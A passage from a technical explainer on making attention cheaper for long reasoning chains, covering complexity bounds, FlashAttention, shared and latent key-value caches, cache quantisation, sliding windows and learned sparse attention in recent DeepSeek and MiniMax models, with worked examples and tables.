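| 128 | 1.97 | 1.5 |

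At a head size of 128, the exponent is 2 − 2/65, or about 1.969. The formula also omits powers of log n and constants that depend on the head size. A single factor of ln n, about 14 at this length, would cancel the gain. Even without these factors, a hundredfold speedup would require a text of 10⁶⁵ tokens.

The exponent is unlikely to improve much soon. Huang and Chen proved that computing attention in a given dimension is at least as hard as finding, for each vector in one list, its largest dot product with any vector in another, and their exponent matches the best known for that older problem.

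The algorithms are also faster if all the queries or all the keys lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the head, because the exponent then depends on the smaller number of dimensions. If the keys filled only 8 dimensions, the exponent would fall to 1.6. But the theorem applies only if the keys lie exactly in such a space, and nothing in a model's design ensures that they do.

The nearly linear algorithm for small entries has a similar problem with large heads. It replaces the exponential with a polynomial in the dot product and then separates the query's part from the key's part, so it computes the sum over the keys only once. When queries and keys have 128 entries each, a polynomial of degree 3 expands into about 366,000 terms, so the method saves work only on texts with more tokens than that. The approximation is also crude, since for a score of −2, the usual cubic approximation to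 the exponential around zero gives −0.33, while the true value is 0.14. A higher degree improves the accuracy but multiplies the number of terms. Duman Keles and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their own linear-time approximation, whose cost grows exponentially with the degree.

### Worst cases and ordinary text

Any algorithm that runs in less time than a lower bound allows must fail on some inputs. The inputs in the proofs encode a search for one matching pair among vectors with no helpful structure. A chain of reasoning does have structure, since it has a topic, repeats itself and often refers to its most recent steps. An algorithm could therefore be fast and accurate on nearly all such text and still fail on the vectors in the proofs. It would take measurements to determine whether attention in real models concentrates on few enough tokens for this to work.

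Even then, a fast algorithm has to find the important tokens. Suppose only 500 of 100,000 keys score high enough to matter for a given query. Summing over those 500 takes little compute, but finding them by computing every score takes as many dot products as before. The theorems show that this search for the largest dot products is hard in the worst case, so a practical method needs text where the important tokens are easy to guess.

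The theorems also concern only the rate of growth. A method 100 times as fast as dense attention at every length would be consistent with all of them, as is a model like Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, in which only a quarter of the layers use full attention. At one million tokens, either would save more computation than the better exponent would at a head size of 128.

A developer can also train a model from the start with a mechanism that needs less computation. Such a model doesn't have to reproduce the output of dense attention, so the bounds on computing attention don't apply to it. The theorem by Alman and Yu still applies, but only to tasks that require something like comparing all pairs. Searching a long record for two contradictory statements may well be such a task. A proof that uses each intermediate result once or twice isn't obviously one.

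## Making exact attention cheaper

Some tasks may require a model to compare any two parts of its text, so it needs access to every earlier token. Several methods keep every token and reduce the resources each comparison uses by a constant factor, so the total still grows with the square of the text's length. They are the natural first choice for long reasoning because the model can still read a number it wrote 50,000 tokens earlier.

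FlashAttention, the best known method for computing exact attention more efficiently, only reorders the calculation and gives the same output apart from rounding. Sharing keys and values between heads changes the model, and storing the key-value cache in fewer bits adds small errors, so both need quality tests.

### FlashAttention

The simplest attention software writes every score to the GPU's main memory, reads the scores back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to mix the values. For a 100,000-token prompt, the scores of one head take up 20 GB in 16-bit numbers. The 64 heads in one layer of Llama 3.1 70B would need 1.28 TB.

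*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by doing all the steps in the small, fast memory on the chip. The GPU used in the paper, an NVIDIA A100, has 192 kB of this memory in each of its 108 processing units and reads it at about 19 TB per second, roughly ten times as fast as its main memory. A long text doesn't fit there, so the software works in blocks, a technique called tiling. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes the scores between them, updates the output and discards the scores before loading the next block.

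Softmax makes this difficult, because it divides by a sum over the whole text, which the software doesn't know until the last block. The solution builds on a method from *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), which finds the largest score and the sum in a single pass. For each query, the software keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and an output that it has not yet divided by the sum (O). A new block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ changes them to

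m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ.

After the last block, the software divides O by ℓ. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format. When a later block contains a larger score, the factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old totals to match. (Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, prints the inverse of this factor in the formula for O, which is a mistake.)

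The three-token example from the first section shows the rescaling. Its scores were 2.83, 1.41 and 0.71, and its values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Suppose the first block holds tokens 2 and 3 and the second holds token 1. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the result.

| Step | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| After tokens 2 and 3 | 1.41 | 1 + 0.493 = 1.493 | (2.47, 12.47) |
| Old totals × e^(1.41 − 2.83) = 0.243 | 2.83 | 0.363 | (0.60, 3.03) |
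| After adding token 1 | 2.83 | 1.363 | (10.60, 3.03) |

Dividing (10.60, 3.03) by 1.363 gives (7.78, 2.22), the same output as before.

Since the scores never leave the chip, the extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. The number of FLOPs doesn't fall, because the software still computes every score. In training it rises, because the backward pass recomputes the scores instead of reading stored ones. When Dao and colleagues measured this on a GPT-2 model with 1,024-token texts, FLOPs rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

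The memory traffic also remains quadratic in the number of tokens, n. It is proportional to n²d²/M, where d is the head size and M is the size of the on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

FlashAttention helps much less in decode, where each step has only one new query. At 100,000 tokens, 8 query heads in Llama 3.1 70B share 51 MB of keys and values, while their scores take only 1.6 MB. Without FlashAttention, writing and rereading the scores and weights adds about an eighth to the memory traffic, so reading the cache takes most of the attention time either way. FlashAttention also doesn't store the scores, which, as Mao and colleagues point out, is an obstacle for methods that use past scores to decide which tokens to discard.

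### How fast exact attention runs now

The gains depend on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the best block size varies with the on-chip memory of each GPU generation. FlashAttention-2 skips blocks that the causal mask hides completely, which makes causal attention 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as attention without the mask. It also divides the work better among the chip's processing units, which helps it reach up to 73% of the A100's peak speed. It reached only 35% on the newer H100, according to *FlashAttention-3*, a blog post about its successor.

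The latest version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026), reports up to 1,613 trillion FLOPs per second on a B200, 71% of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, NVIDIA's own library. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and are about as fast.

On the B200, the softmax takes as long as the matrix arithmetic, although it makes up less than 1% of the operations. With 128 entries per head, each score needs 512 FLOPs of multiplication and addition, plus one exponential. Each processing unit can do 8,192 of these FLOPs per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, so both jobs take a sixteenth of a cycle per score. FlashAttention-4 overlaps the two and computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial on other circuits. It also skips the rescaling step when the largest score has risen only a little. According to the developers'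 blog post *FlashAttention-4*, skipping it doesn't change the final result, because the sum and the output still use the same reference score.

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) measured FlashAttention-4 again in September in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. FlashAttention-4 ran at 1,510 trillion FLOPs per second with a causal mask and 32,768 tokens. Their own program was 13% faster without a causal mask but slightly slower with one, which language models need. In training without the mask, its query gradients were also less accurate, with a relative error of up to 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for FlashAttention-4.

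Better programs can add little more speed. A B200 peaks at 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second, so even a perfect program could compute causal attention only about 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-4.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

A server decodes faster when it has a smaller key-value cache to read. In the original Transformer, every head has its own keys and values. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) introduced multi-query attention, in which the heads in a layer keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. In a translation model with 8 heads, this cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training time hardly changed.

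Quality fell only slightly, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rising from 29.9 to 30.2 on a language-modelling test. Shazeer kept the number of parameters constant by widening the feed-forward part. A model with only one query head would have an equally small cache, but its perplexity was 31.2, so most of the benefit of many heads comes from the separate queries. The texts in the translation test had at most 256 tokens, so these results give little information about long reasoning.

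*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. The paper found that quality was close to that of a separate set for each head, and speed close to that of a single set for all heads. A developer can convert an existing model to shared keys and values with about 5% of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 70B uses grouped-query attention with 8 groups. The older and much smaller Llama 2 13B has a separate set for each head, and Singh calculates that its cache takes 820 kB per token, 2.5 times as much as Llama 3.1 70B's.

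### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek-V2 shrinks the cache to 576 numbers per token and layer with another method, called multi-head latent attention. It compresses the information for all heads into one vector c of 512 numbers, and stores only c and 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Each head i has a learned matrix Uᵢ that turns c into a key and another that turns c into a value, so the heads can still have different keys and values, unlike in multi-query attention.

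The server doesn't have to rebuild the keys at every step, because

q · (Uᵢc) = (Uᵢᵀq) · c.

The model multiplies the new query q by Uᵢᵀ once and compares the result directly with all the stored vectors. For the values, it takes the weighted sum of the stored vectors and then expands that sum once. The position numbers are kept separate because the usual way of encoding position rotates each key by a different angle. That rotation would come between q and Uᵢ, so the model could no longer multiply q by Uᵢᵀ once and use the result for every stored vector.

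The next table applies each design to a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers and 64 query heads of 128 entries each), using 16-bit numbers.

| Design | Stored per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | FLOPs per byte of cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets for all heads | 64 keys and 64 values | 2,621 kB | 262 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 8 keys and 8 values | 328 kB | 33 GB | 8 |
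| Latent attention | 576 numbers | 92 kB | 9.2 GB | 121 |
| Multi-query | 1 key and 1 value | 41 kB | 4.1 GB | 64 |

Latent attention needs more arithmetic because each head works with vectors of 576 and 512 numbers instead of 128. One comparison takes 2,176 FLOPs instead of 512, so the crossover length, where attention takes as many FLOPs as the weights, would fall from 54,000 tokens to about 13,000. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile in decode, where the arithmetic units are mostly idle. In prefill, the server can rebuild the keys and values instead. Zadouri and colleagues list 192 numbers per key and 128 per value for DeepSeek-V3, so a comparison using the rebuilt keys and values takes 640 FLOPs.

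### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantisation stores each number in the cache with 8, 4 or 2 bits instead of 16. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the keys and values into small groups and stores the range of each group. The weights can be compressed once in advance, but *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) points out that the cache has to be compressed while the model is running.

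Outliers cause most of the difficulty. If a group contains numbers between −1 and 1 and a single 30, the 16 available levels are about 2 apart, and nearly all the differences between the small numbers are lost. In keys, outliers tend to occur in the same few entries for every token. KIVI, a 2-bit method that Singh describes, therefore groups the same key entry across many tokens, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. It groups the entries of value vectors by token and keeps the most recent tokens at full precision.

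Errors in keys also do more damage than errors in values, because keys help determine the scores, and softmax raises e to the power of each score. An error of +0.5 in a score multiplies that token's weight by 1.65 before normalisation. An error in a value changes the output only in proportion to the token's weight. *ThinKV* (2025) tested this on a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model with programming problems, lowering the precision of either the keys or the values in one kind of passage at a time. In passages of actual reasoning, the keys were much more sensitive to lower precision than the values. Passages that carried out a plan tolerated 4 bits, and transitions between ideas tolerated 2.

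Long chains are a harder test than short answers, because the model writes each new token using slightly wrong information about the earlier ones. The published results on reasoning tasks vary widely:

| Test | Bits per number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters | 8 | Minimal loss |
| A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same study | 8 | Almost complete loss of performance |
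| KVarN on maths, programming and instruction-following | 2.3 | Nearly no loss |

The first two rows come from *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025), which used the 8-bit formats built into the serving software vLLM. The third comes from *KVarN* (2026), whose method corrects the scale of each token to stop errors from accumulating and adds 0.18% to the running time. One of its tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so it can't rule out a loss of a few percentage points. Still, the failure at 8 bits and the success at 2.3 show that the number of bits alone is a poor guide to quality. *MixKVQ* (2025) supports this, finding that the precision an entry of the keys needs depends on how hard it is to round and how much the current queries use it. Developers should therefore test their own combination of model and method, with chains as long as those in real use.

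The speedup from a smaller cache depends on how much of the reading time the cache accounts for. Singh calculates that for a Llama model of this size with 128,000 tokens of context, a 2-bit cache makes decoding at most 1.25 times as fast for a single user, because the server still has to read all the weights. With 32 users, the limit is 4.82 times. Speedups from separate methods can't be multiplied together. For one user with 512,000 tokens, shrinking the cache eightfold gives a speedup of 1.91 and shrinking it twofold gives 1.37, but combining the two to shrink it sixteenfold gives only 2.05, not their product of 2.6.

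### Splitting one sequence across many accelerators

When the cache for a single text is too large for one GPU, the operator can divide it among several. With grouped-query attention and 8 sets of keys and values, each of 8 GPUs can hold one set. This split doesn't work for multi-query or latent attention, where every head needs the same stored data and each GPU would have to hold a full copy.

Splitting the cache by tokens works for all the designs and uses the formula from FlashAttention. Each GPU computes m, ℓ and O for its own stretch of the text. The GPUs then rescale and add their results, as a single chip does with results from its blocks, and the output is exact. In the Llama example, each GPU sends about 33 kB per layer for each token, whereas with 8 GPUs its share of a one-million-token cache is about 512 MB per layer.

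The cache and weights for that text total 469 GB. Eight Rubin GPUs can read them in about 3 milliseconds per token, ignoring communication between the GPUs. One GPU with enough memory would take 24 milliseconds. Using eight GPUs therefore cuts the user's wait to an eighth, but each token still takes 24 milliseconds of GPU time in total. In practice the total can be higher, and *SPLASH* (2026) reports that adding GPUs only for their memory sharply lowers the number of tokens each GPU produces per second.

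That paper's alternative is to keep most of the cache in slower memory, but then the model can't read all of it at every step. An ordinary connection between a GPU and the server's main memory carries about 64 GB per second, according to Singh. Reading a 33 GB cache over that connection would take about half a second per token, compared with 1.7 milliseconds from a Rubin GPU's own memory.

In prefill, the causal mask means that dividing the prompt evenly among GPUs divides the work unevenly. If 8 GPUs each take one consecutive eighth of the prompt, the last does 23% of the comparisons, nearly twice an equal share, and the others have to wait for it. Cutting the prompt into 16 equal pieces and giving each GPU one early and one late piece balances the work.

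### How much longer a chain can get

If the compute a reasoning chain requires is proportional to the square of its length, reducing the compute per comparison by a factor of c allows a chain only √c times as long for the same total compute. A tenfold reduction therefore allows a chain about 3.2 times as long.

Suppose an operator runs the Llama example on one Rubin GPU and keeps its memory full with users at all stages of their chains. As before, 147 GB is free for caches and each step takes about 15 milliseconds. With b bytes of cache per token, the GPU time for a chain of g tokens is then

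15 ms × b × g² / (2 × 147 GB).

A chain of 30,000 tokens with grouped-query attention and a 16-bit cache takes about 15 seconds of GPU time. The table shows how long the chain could be with other designs in the same GPU time, assuming the weights stay the same size.

| Cache design | Cache per token | Affordable chain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets for all heads, 16 bits | 2,621 kB | 10,600 tokens |
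| Grouped-query, 16 bits | 328 kB | 30,000 tokens |
| Latent attention, 16 bits | 92 kB | 57,000 tokens |
| Grouped-query, 4 bits | 82 kB | 60,000 tokens |
| Grouped-query, 2.3 bits | 47 kB | 79,000 tokens |
| Latent attention, 8 bits | 46 kB | 80,000 tokens |

From the first row to the last, the cache shrinks by a factor of 57 and the chain grows by a factor of 7.5. An operator who already uses grouped-query attention can still gain a factor of about 2.7 if the model keeps its accuracy at the lower precision. The user waits longer, though, because 80,000 steps of 15 milliseconds each take 20 minutes.

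As the cache shrinks, arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. With latent attention at 4 bits, the square-root rule predicts 113,000 tokens, but the arithmetic for a step would then take about 22 milliseconds, longer than reading the memory. In prefill and training, a smaller cache saves little time because arithmetic is usually already the limit. A perfect program for causal attention would be 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but would allow texts only about 1.2 times as long.

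A chain of one million tokens within the same 15 seconds would require a cache about 1,100 times smaller than the 16-bit grouped-query cache, or 295 bytes per token across all 80 layers. That is less than 4 bytes per token in each layer.

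## Attending to a selected part of the past

A model with dense attention reads a cache entry for every token in the text, however small each entry is. Sparse attention limits each new token to a subset of the earlier ones, and the hard part is choosing that subset. If the subset always has 2,000 tokens, attention takes as long at token 10,000 as at token 100,000.

### Sliding windows

The simplest method is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens, whatever they contain, and the software deletes older keys and values. With a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer, Llama 3.1 70B would need at most 11 billion FLOPs per token for attention, about 8% of what the weights take, and its cache would stop growing at 1.3 GB.

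Older tokens can still influence the current one indirectly. Suppose the window covers four tokens, including the current one. In the first layer, token 4 takes in information from token 1. In the second layer, token 7 attends to token 4, whose vector now carries some of that information, and in the third layer token 10 can get it from token 7. With a window of w tokens, each layer extends the reach by w − 1 tokens, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives the maximum for L layers as L(w − 1). For Llama's 80 layers and a window of 4,096, this is about 328,000 tokens.

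The useful reach is much shorter. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that it grows more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens. A number from 50,000 tokens ago would have to pass through at least 13 layers, sharing a fixed-width vector with other information at each one. The model would also have to pass the number on before processing any later text that showed the number was needed.

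Windows can also fail because they drop the first few tokens of a text. Language models put a lot of attention on these tokens, whatever they are. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and models learn to use the first tokens, known as attention sinks, for this. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reports that performance collapses when the window moves past them. A common remedy is to keep the first four tokens permanently and use the other w − 4 places for the latest tokens.

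Many designs also let a few layers attend to the whole text, so distant tokens remain directly readable. If 20 of Llama's 80 layers stayed dense and the other 60 had a window of 4,096 tokens, attention at 100,000 tokens would take 28% of the original FLOPs, and the cache would shrink from 33 GB to 9.2 GB. Attention FLOPs would still grow quadratically with the length of the text because of the 20 dense layers, but with about a quarter of the original constant.

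A fixed pattern also lowers quality. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 10-billion-parameter model that attended to the same number of tokens per step. One attended to the start of the text and a recent window, while the other learned which parts to attend to. The window version had higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training. Because the window version had no dense layers, the result is stronger evidence against using windows alone than against combining them with dense layers.

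### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek (2025) introduced a learned selection in September of that year with the experimental model V3.2-Exp. The design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, adds a small component called an indexer to each layer. The indexer gives every earlier token a score, and attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

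I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ).

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Head j computes a query qₜⱼ and a weight wₜⱼ from the current token. Each earlier token has one indexer key kₛ, which all the heads share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and is faster to compute than softmax. The indexer also saves time by using 8-bit numbers.

For example, suppose two heads have the queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) and the weights 0.5 and 1, and three earlier tokens have the indexer keys (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first token scores 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 5. The second scores 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1, because ReLU changes the second head's product from −1 to 0. The third scores 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. If attention can read only two tokens, it reads the first and the third.

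Ordinary training can't teach the indexer what to select. It adjusts a model to reduce the error in predicting the next token, but a slight change in an indexer score usually changes neither the selection nor the error. DeepSeek-AI instead trained the indexer to imitate dense attention, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes. They started from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and froze everything but the new indexers. For each token, they added up the attention weights of all heads and trained the indexer to produce the same distribution. This stage used 2.1 billion tokens. They then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to attending to fewer tokens. The indexer continued to imitate the main attention, but only on the tokens it had selected.

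Only part of the cost of one step now grows with the length of the text. V3.2 uses latent attention with 128 heads, which takes about 279,000 FLOPs per layer for each token it reads. *DeepSeek-V4* lists an indexer with 64 heads of 128 entries. If V3.2's indexer is the same size, it takes about 16,000 FLOPs per layer for each token it scores, about a seventeenth as many. The table gives billions of FLOPs per new token in one layer. The last row is hypothetical, since the developers trained V3.2 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

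| Tokens in the text | Dense attention | Indexer | Attention to 2,048 tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 3.8 times |
| 100,000 | 28 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 12.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 279 | 16 | 0.57 | 16.4 times |

Beyond about 35,000 tokens, the indexer takes more arithmetic than the attention it selects tokens for. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the total over a whole chain is still quadratic, because every layer scores all earlier tokens again for each new one. The reduction can never exceed a factor of 17, so by the square-root rule, the same attention arithmetic allows a chain at most about four times as long.

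In NVIDIA's test at 128,000 tokens, dense attention took 91% of a layer's prefill time in DeepSeek-R1. In V3.2, the indexer and the sorting of its scores took 47%, and attention to the selected tokens took 24%. If the rest of the layer takes equally long in both models, a V3.2 layer is about 3.2 times as fast as an R1 layer. That is a large gain, but much smaller than one would expect from the reduction in attention FLOPs.

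The method uses more memory than dense attention, because any token might be selected later, so the server has to keep them all and store the indexer keys as well. In 16-bit numbers, each token takes 1,152 bytes per layer for latent attention and 256 for the indexer, a 22% increase. But the server reads much less of this data at each step. At 100,000 tokens, it reads 28 MB of indexer keys and selected entries per layer, compared with 115 MB for dense attention. A server with a full memory therefore runs each step faster, but can't take on more users.

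DeepSeek-AI found no substantial loss of quality. V3.2-Exp had benchmark scores similar to those of V3.1-Terminus, and users of a public comparison site rated the two about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. But V3.2-Exp had also been trained on 944 billion more tokens, from data prepared for long texts, and this extra training could have hidden a small loss from sparse attention.

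### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. It addresses two problems that V3.2 leaves unsolved, the indexer's scan and the size of the cache, by merging neighbouring tokens before storing them. Its layers alternate between two kinds of attention.

Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. The model computes two candidate vectors of 512 numbers for each token, a and b, along with learned importance scores. Entry i combines the a vectors of its own four tokens with the b vectors of the four tokens before them:

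Cᵢ = Σ (own four) sⱼ ⊙ aⱼ + Σ (previous four) rⱼ ⊙ bⱼ

The weights s and r come from a softmax over all eight tokens, computed separately for each of the 512 numbers. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. Because the groups overlap, a phrase that crosses the boundary between two of them can still end up in one merged entry. An indexer like V3.2's then scores the merged entries, and attention reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the top 512 in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

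Heavily compressed attention merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. One million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so these layers need no indexer.

Each entry serves as both key and value for all the heads, which halves the storage. The rotation that encodes a key's position therefore also applies to the value, which makes the output depend on the token's absolute position. The model corrects this by rotating the output back by the angle of the current position.

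Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens in unmerged form. A token can't use an entry that contains later tokens, so without this window it couldn't attend to nearby earlier tokens whose group was still incomplete. Near the start of a text, a heavily compressed layer would have nothing to read, as the developers of the serving software vLLM point out.

For a text of one million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* compares both models with V3.2:

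| Model | Active parameters | FLOPs per token | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

DeepSeek-AI counts FLOPs in 8-bit equivalents. If a 16-bit operation counts as two and a 4-bit operation as half, the published dimensions give 26.8% and 10.0%, reproducing both FLOP figures. The calculation assumes that V3.2's indexer has 64 heads and that attention to the selected entries runs in 16 bits.

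The saving is much smaller at the lengths of most reasoning chains. If every FLOP is counted equally, V4-Pro needs 82% as many FLOPs as V3.2 for a new token at a length of 30,000 tokens, and 61% as many at 100,000. Below a few thousand tokens, V4-Pro has no advantage because it has more active parameters than V3.2.

The crossover length shows the progress more clearly. In decode, attention and the indexer together take as many FLOPs as the weights at these lengths:

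| Design | Crossover length |
|---|---|
| V3.1-Terminus, dense latent attention | 4,400 tokens |
| V3.2 | 39,000 tokens |
| V4-Pro | 470,000 tokens |

DeepSeek-AI's tests at maximum effort, which allow up to 384,000 tokens, stay below V4-Pro's crossover. Total computation still grows quadratically with length because, for each new token, the indexer scores one entry for every four earlier tokens and the heavily compressed layers read one for every 128.

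The cache shrinks by the same proportion at nearly every length. vLLM's developers calculate that the cache for a text of about one million tokens takes up 10.3 GB in V4-Pro with 16-bit numbers, compared with 90 GB in a model like V3.2. Storing most of the numbers in 8 or 4 bits halves V4-Pro's cache, to about 5 kB per token. A server with 10 GB of memory for each user could then hold about two million tokens per user, instead of 31,000 with Llama 3.1 70B.

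When a server saves a long prompt to disk for reuse, storing the small windows' unmerged entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as storing the merged ones. One of DeepSeek-AI's solutions is to save no unmerged entries and recompute the end of the prompt when a user returns. Each layer's window depends on 128 tokens in the layer below, so V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, has to recompute the last 7,808 tokens.

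DeepSeek-AI trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion tokens and introduced the selection once the training texts were 64,000 tokens long. V4-Pro had a longer dense stage. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the base models of V4-Pro and V4-Flash scored 51.5 and 44.7, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. But the training data and much of the architecture had also changed, and there was no dense version of V4 to compare with, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the selection.

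*DeepSeek-V4* reports a retrieval test in which the model has to reproduce one of eight similar passages. V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at one million. Models with dense attention can also get worse at such lengths, so the drop can't be attributed to merging or selection without a comparison.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a successor model whose layers share cache entries and selections. The model also stores the main cache in 4-bit numbers. Together with other changes, these make the cache about four times smaller again.

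### MiniMax Sparse Attention

When single tokens are selected, the 2,048 chosen entries are scattered across memory, which GPUs read more slowly than long continuous stretches. Lai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company MiniMax, designed a method that selects blocks of 128 consecutive tokens and works with ordinary grouped-query attention. MiniMax's M3, which is newer than the dense M2.7, uses this method.

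The test model has 109 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. Its 64 query heads are split into four groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. Each group has one index query, and each token has one index key that all four groups use. The indexer scores every token and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token, so a single highly relevant token can bring in its whole block. Each group then reads 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, made up of the block that contains the current token and the 15 other blocks with the highest scores.

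V3.2 makes one selection per layer for all its heads, whereas the four groups here can select different parts of the text. In practice, all four selected the start of the text and the most recent blocks, but differed in which distant blocks they selected. The model thus learned the pattern of a sliding window with attention sinks and used its remaining selections for retrieval.

For a text of N tokens, Lai and colleagues give the attention FLOPs in one layer as

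dense: 2HdN²

sparse: G·d′·N² + 4HdN × 2,048,

where H is the number of query heads, d their size, G the number of groups and d′ the size of an index key. The index term still contains N², but with 4 index queries instead of 64 heads and no values to mix, it is 32 times smaller than the dense term if d′ is 128. At one million tokens, the formula gives the 28.4-fold reduction that the paper reports, and the index scan accounts for 89% of what remains.

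On an H800 GPU, the measured speedup was 14.2-fold in prefill and 7.6-fold in decode. Reduced memory traffic probably explains the decode speedup. Dense attention reads 2,048 bytes per token in each layer, while the indexer reads 256 bytes if its keys have 128 16-bit entries. Including the reads of the selected blocks, total traffic falls by a factor of 7.9, close to the measured 7.6.

In prefill, the software loads each block once and processes all the queries that selected it, instead of loading 16 blocks for every query. This raises arithmetic intensity from about 16 to 85 FLOPs per byte. Nearly every query selects the first block, so the software has to divide the work on that block among many processing units.

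Lai and colleagues trained a sparse and a dense model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens each, and the two training curves were almost indistinguishable. They also converted a dense model to sparse attention for the last 400 billion of its 3 trillion tokens.

| Test | Dense | Sparse from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
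| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

This comparison is fairer than DeepSeek-AI's because all three models had the same amount of training. It is strong evidence that a model can learn normally with sparse attention, but weaker evidence about long reasoning. A model that reads 2,048 tokens reads all of any shorter text, and many questions in the first four tests are that short. Those questions test whether sparse training harmed the model in general, but not whether the model finds the right tokens.

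Smaller experiments showed that the indexer needs careful training. As at DeepSeek-AI, the indexer learned to imitate the main attention. When the researchers let this objective also change the rest of the model, scores on short texts gradually fell. They attribute the drop to the main attention becoming simpler, and so easier to imitate, rather than the indexer improving. Starting the selection at the first training step also hurt, because attention patterns change quickly early on and the indexer's choices are nearly random.

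### What the three designs store, scan and read

The table is for a text of one million tokens, with byte counts based on 16-bit numbers. "Scanned" counts the indexer keys that a layer compares with each new token, and "read" counts the entries that attention then uses.

| Design | Stored per layer | Bytes per token of text | Scanned | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One latent entry and one indexer key per token | 1,408 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 tokens |
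| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 30 layers | One entry and one indexer key per 4 tokens | 320 | 250,000 | 1,024 merged entries and 128 recent tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31 layers | One entry per 128 tokens | 8 | None | 7,800 merged entries and 128 recent tokens |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | Four keys, four values and one index key per token | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 tokens per group |

V3.2 and MiniMax's model keep every token in its original form, so they can in principle recover any detail. V4 trades some of this ability for a much smaller cache. All three still scan a number of entries proportional to the length of the text. Newer methods try to skip most of the scan. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates them by recall, the share of the entries a full scan would select that they also find.

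### When selection fails

When the indexer misses an important token, the mistake can't be detected from the output alone, because softmax makes the remaining tokens' weights sum to 1. In the three-token example from the first section, token 1 had a weight of 0.734 and the output was (7.78, 2.22). If the indexer selected only tokens 2 and 3, their weights would rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would change to (1.65, 8.35). Leaving out only token 3 would give (8.04, 1.96), which is much closer to the original output. A good indexer therefore needs to find the tokens with large weights, but it can miss some with small weights.

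Results in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) show how much poor selection can hurt performance. In these tests, only some of V3.2's layers ran an indexer, and the others reused its selection. The table gives the change in score without further training.

| Layers with their own indexer | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
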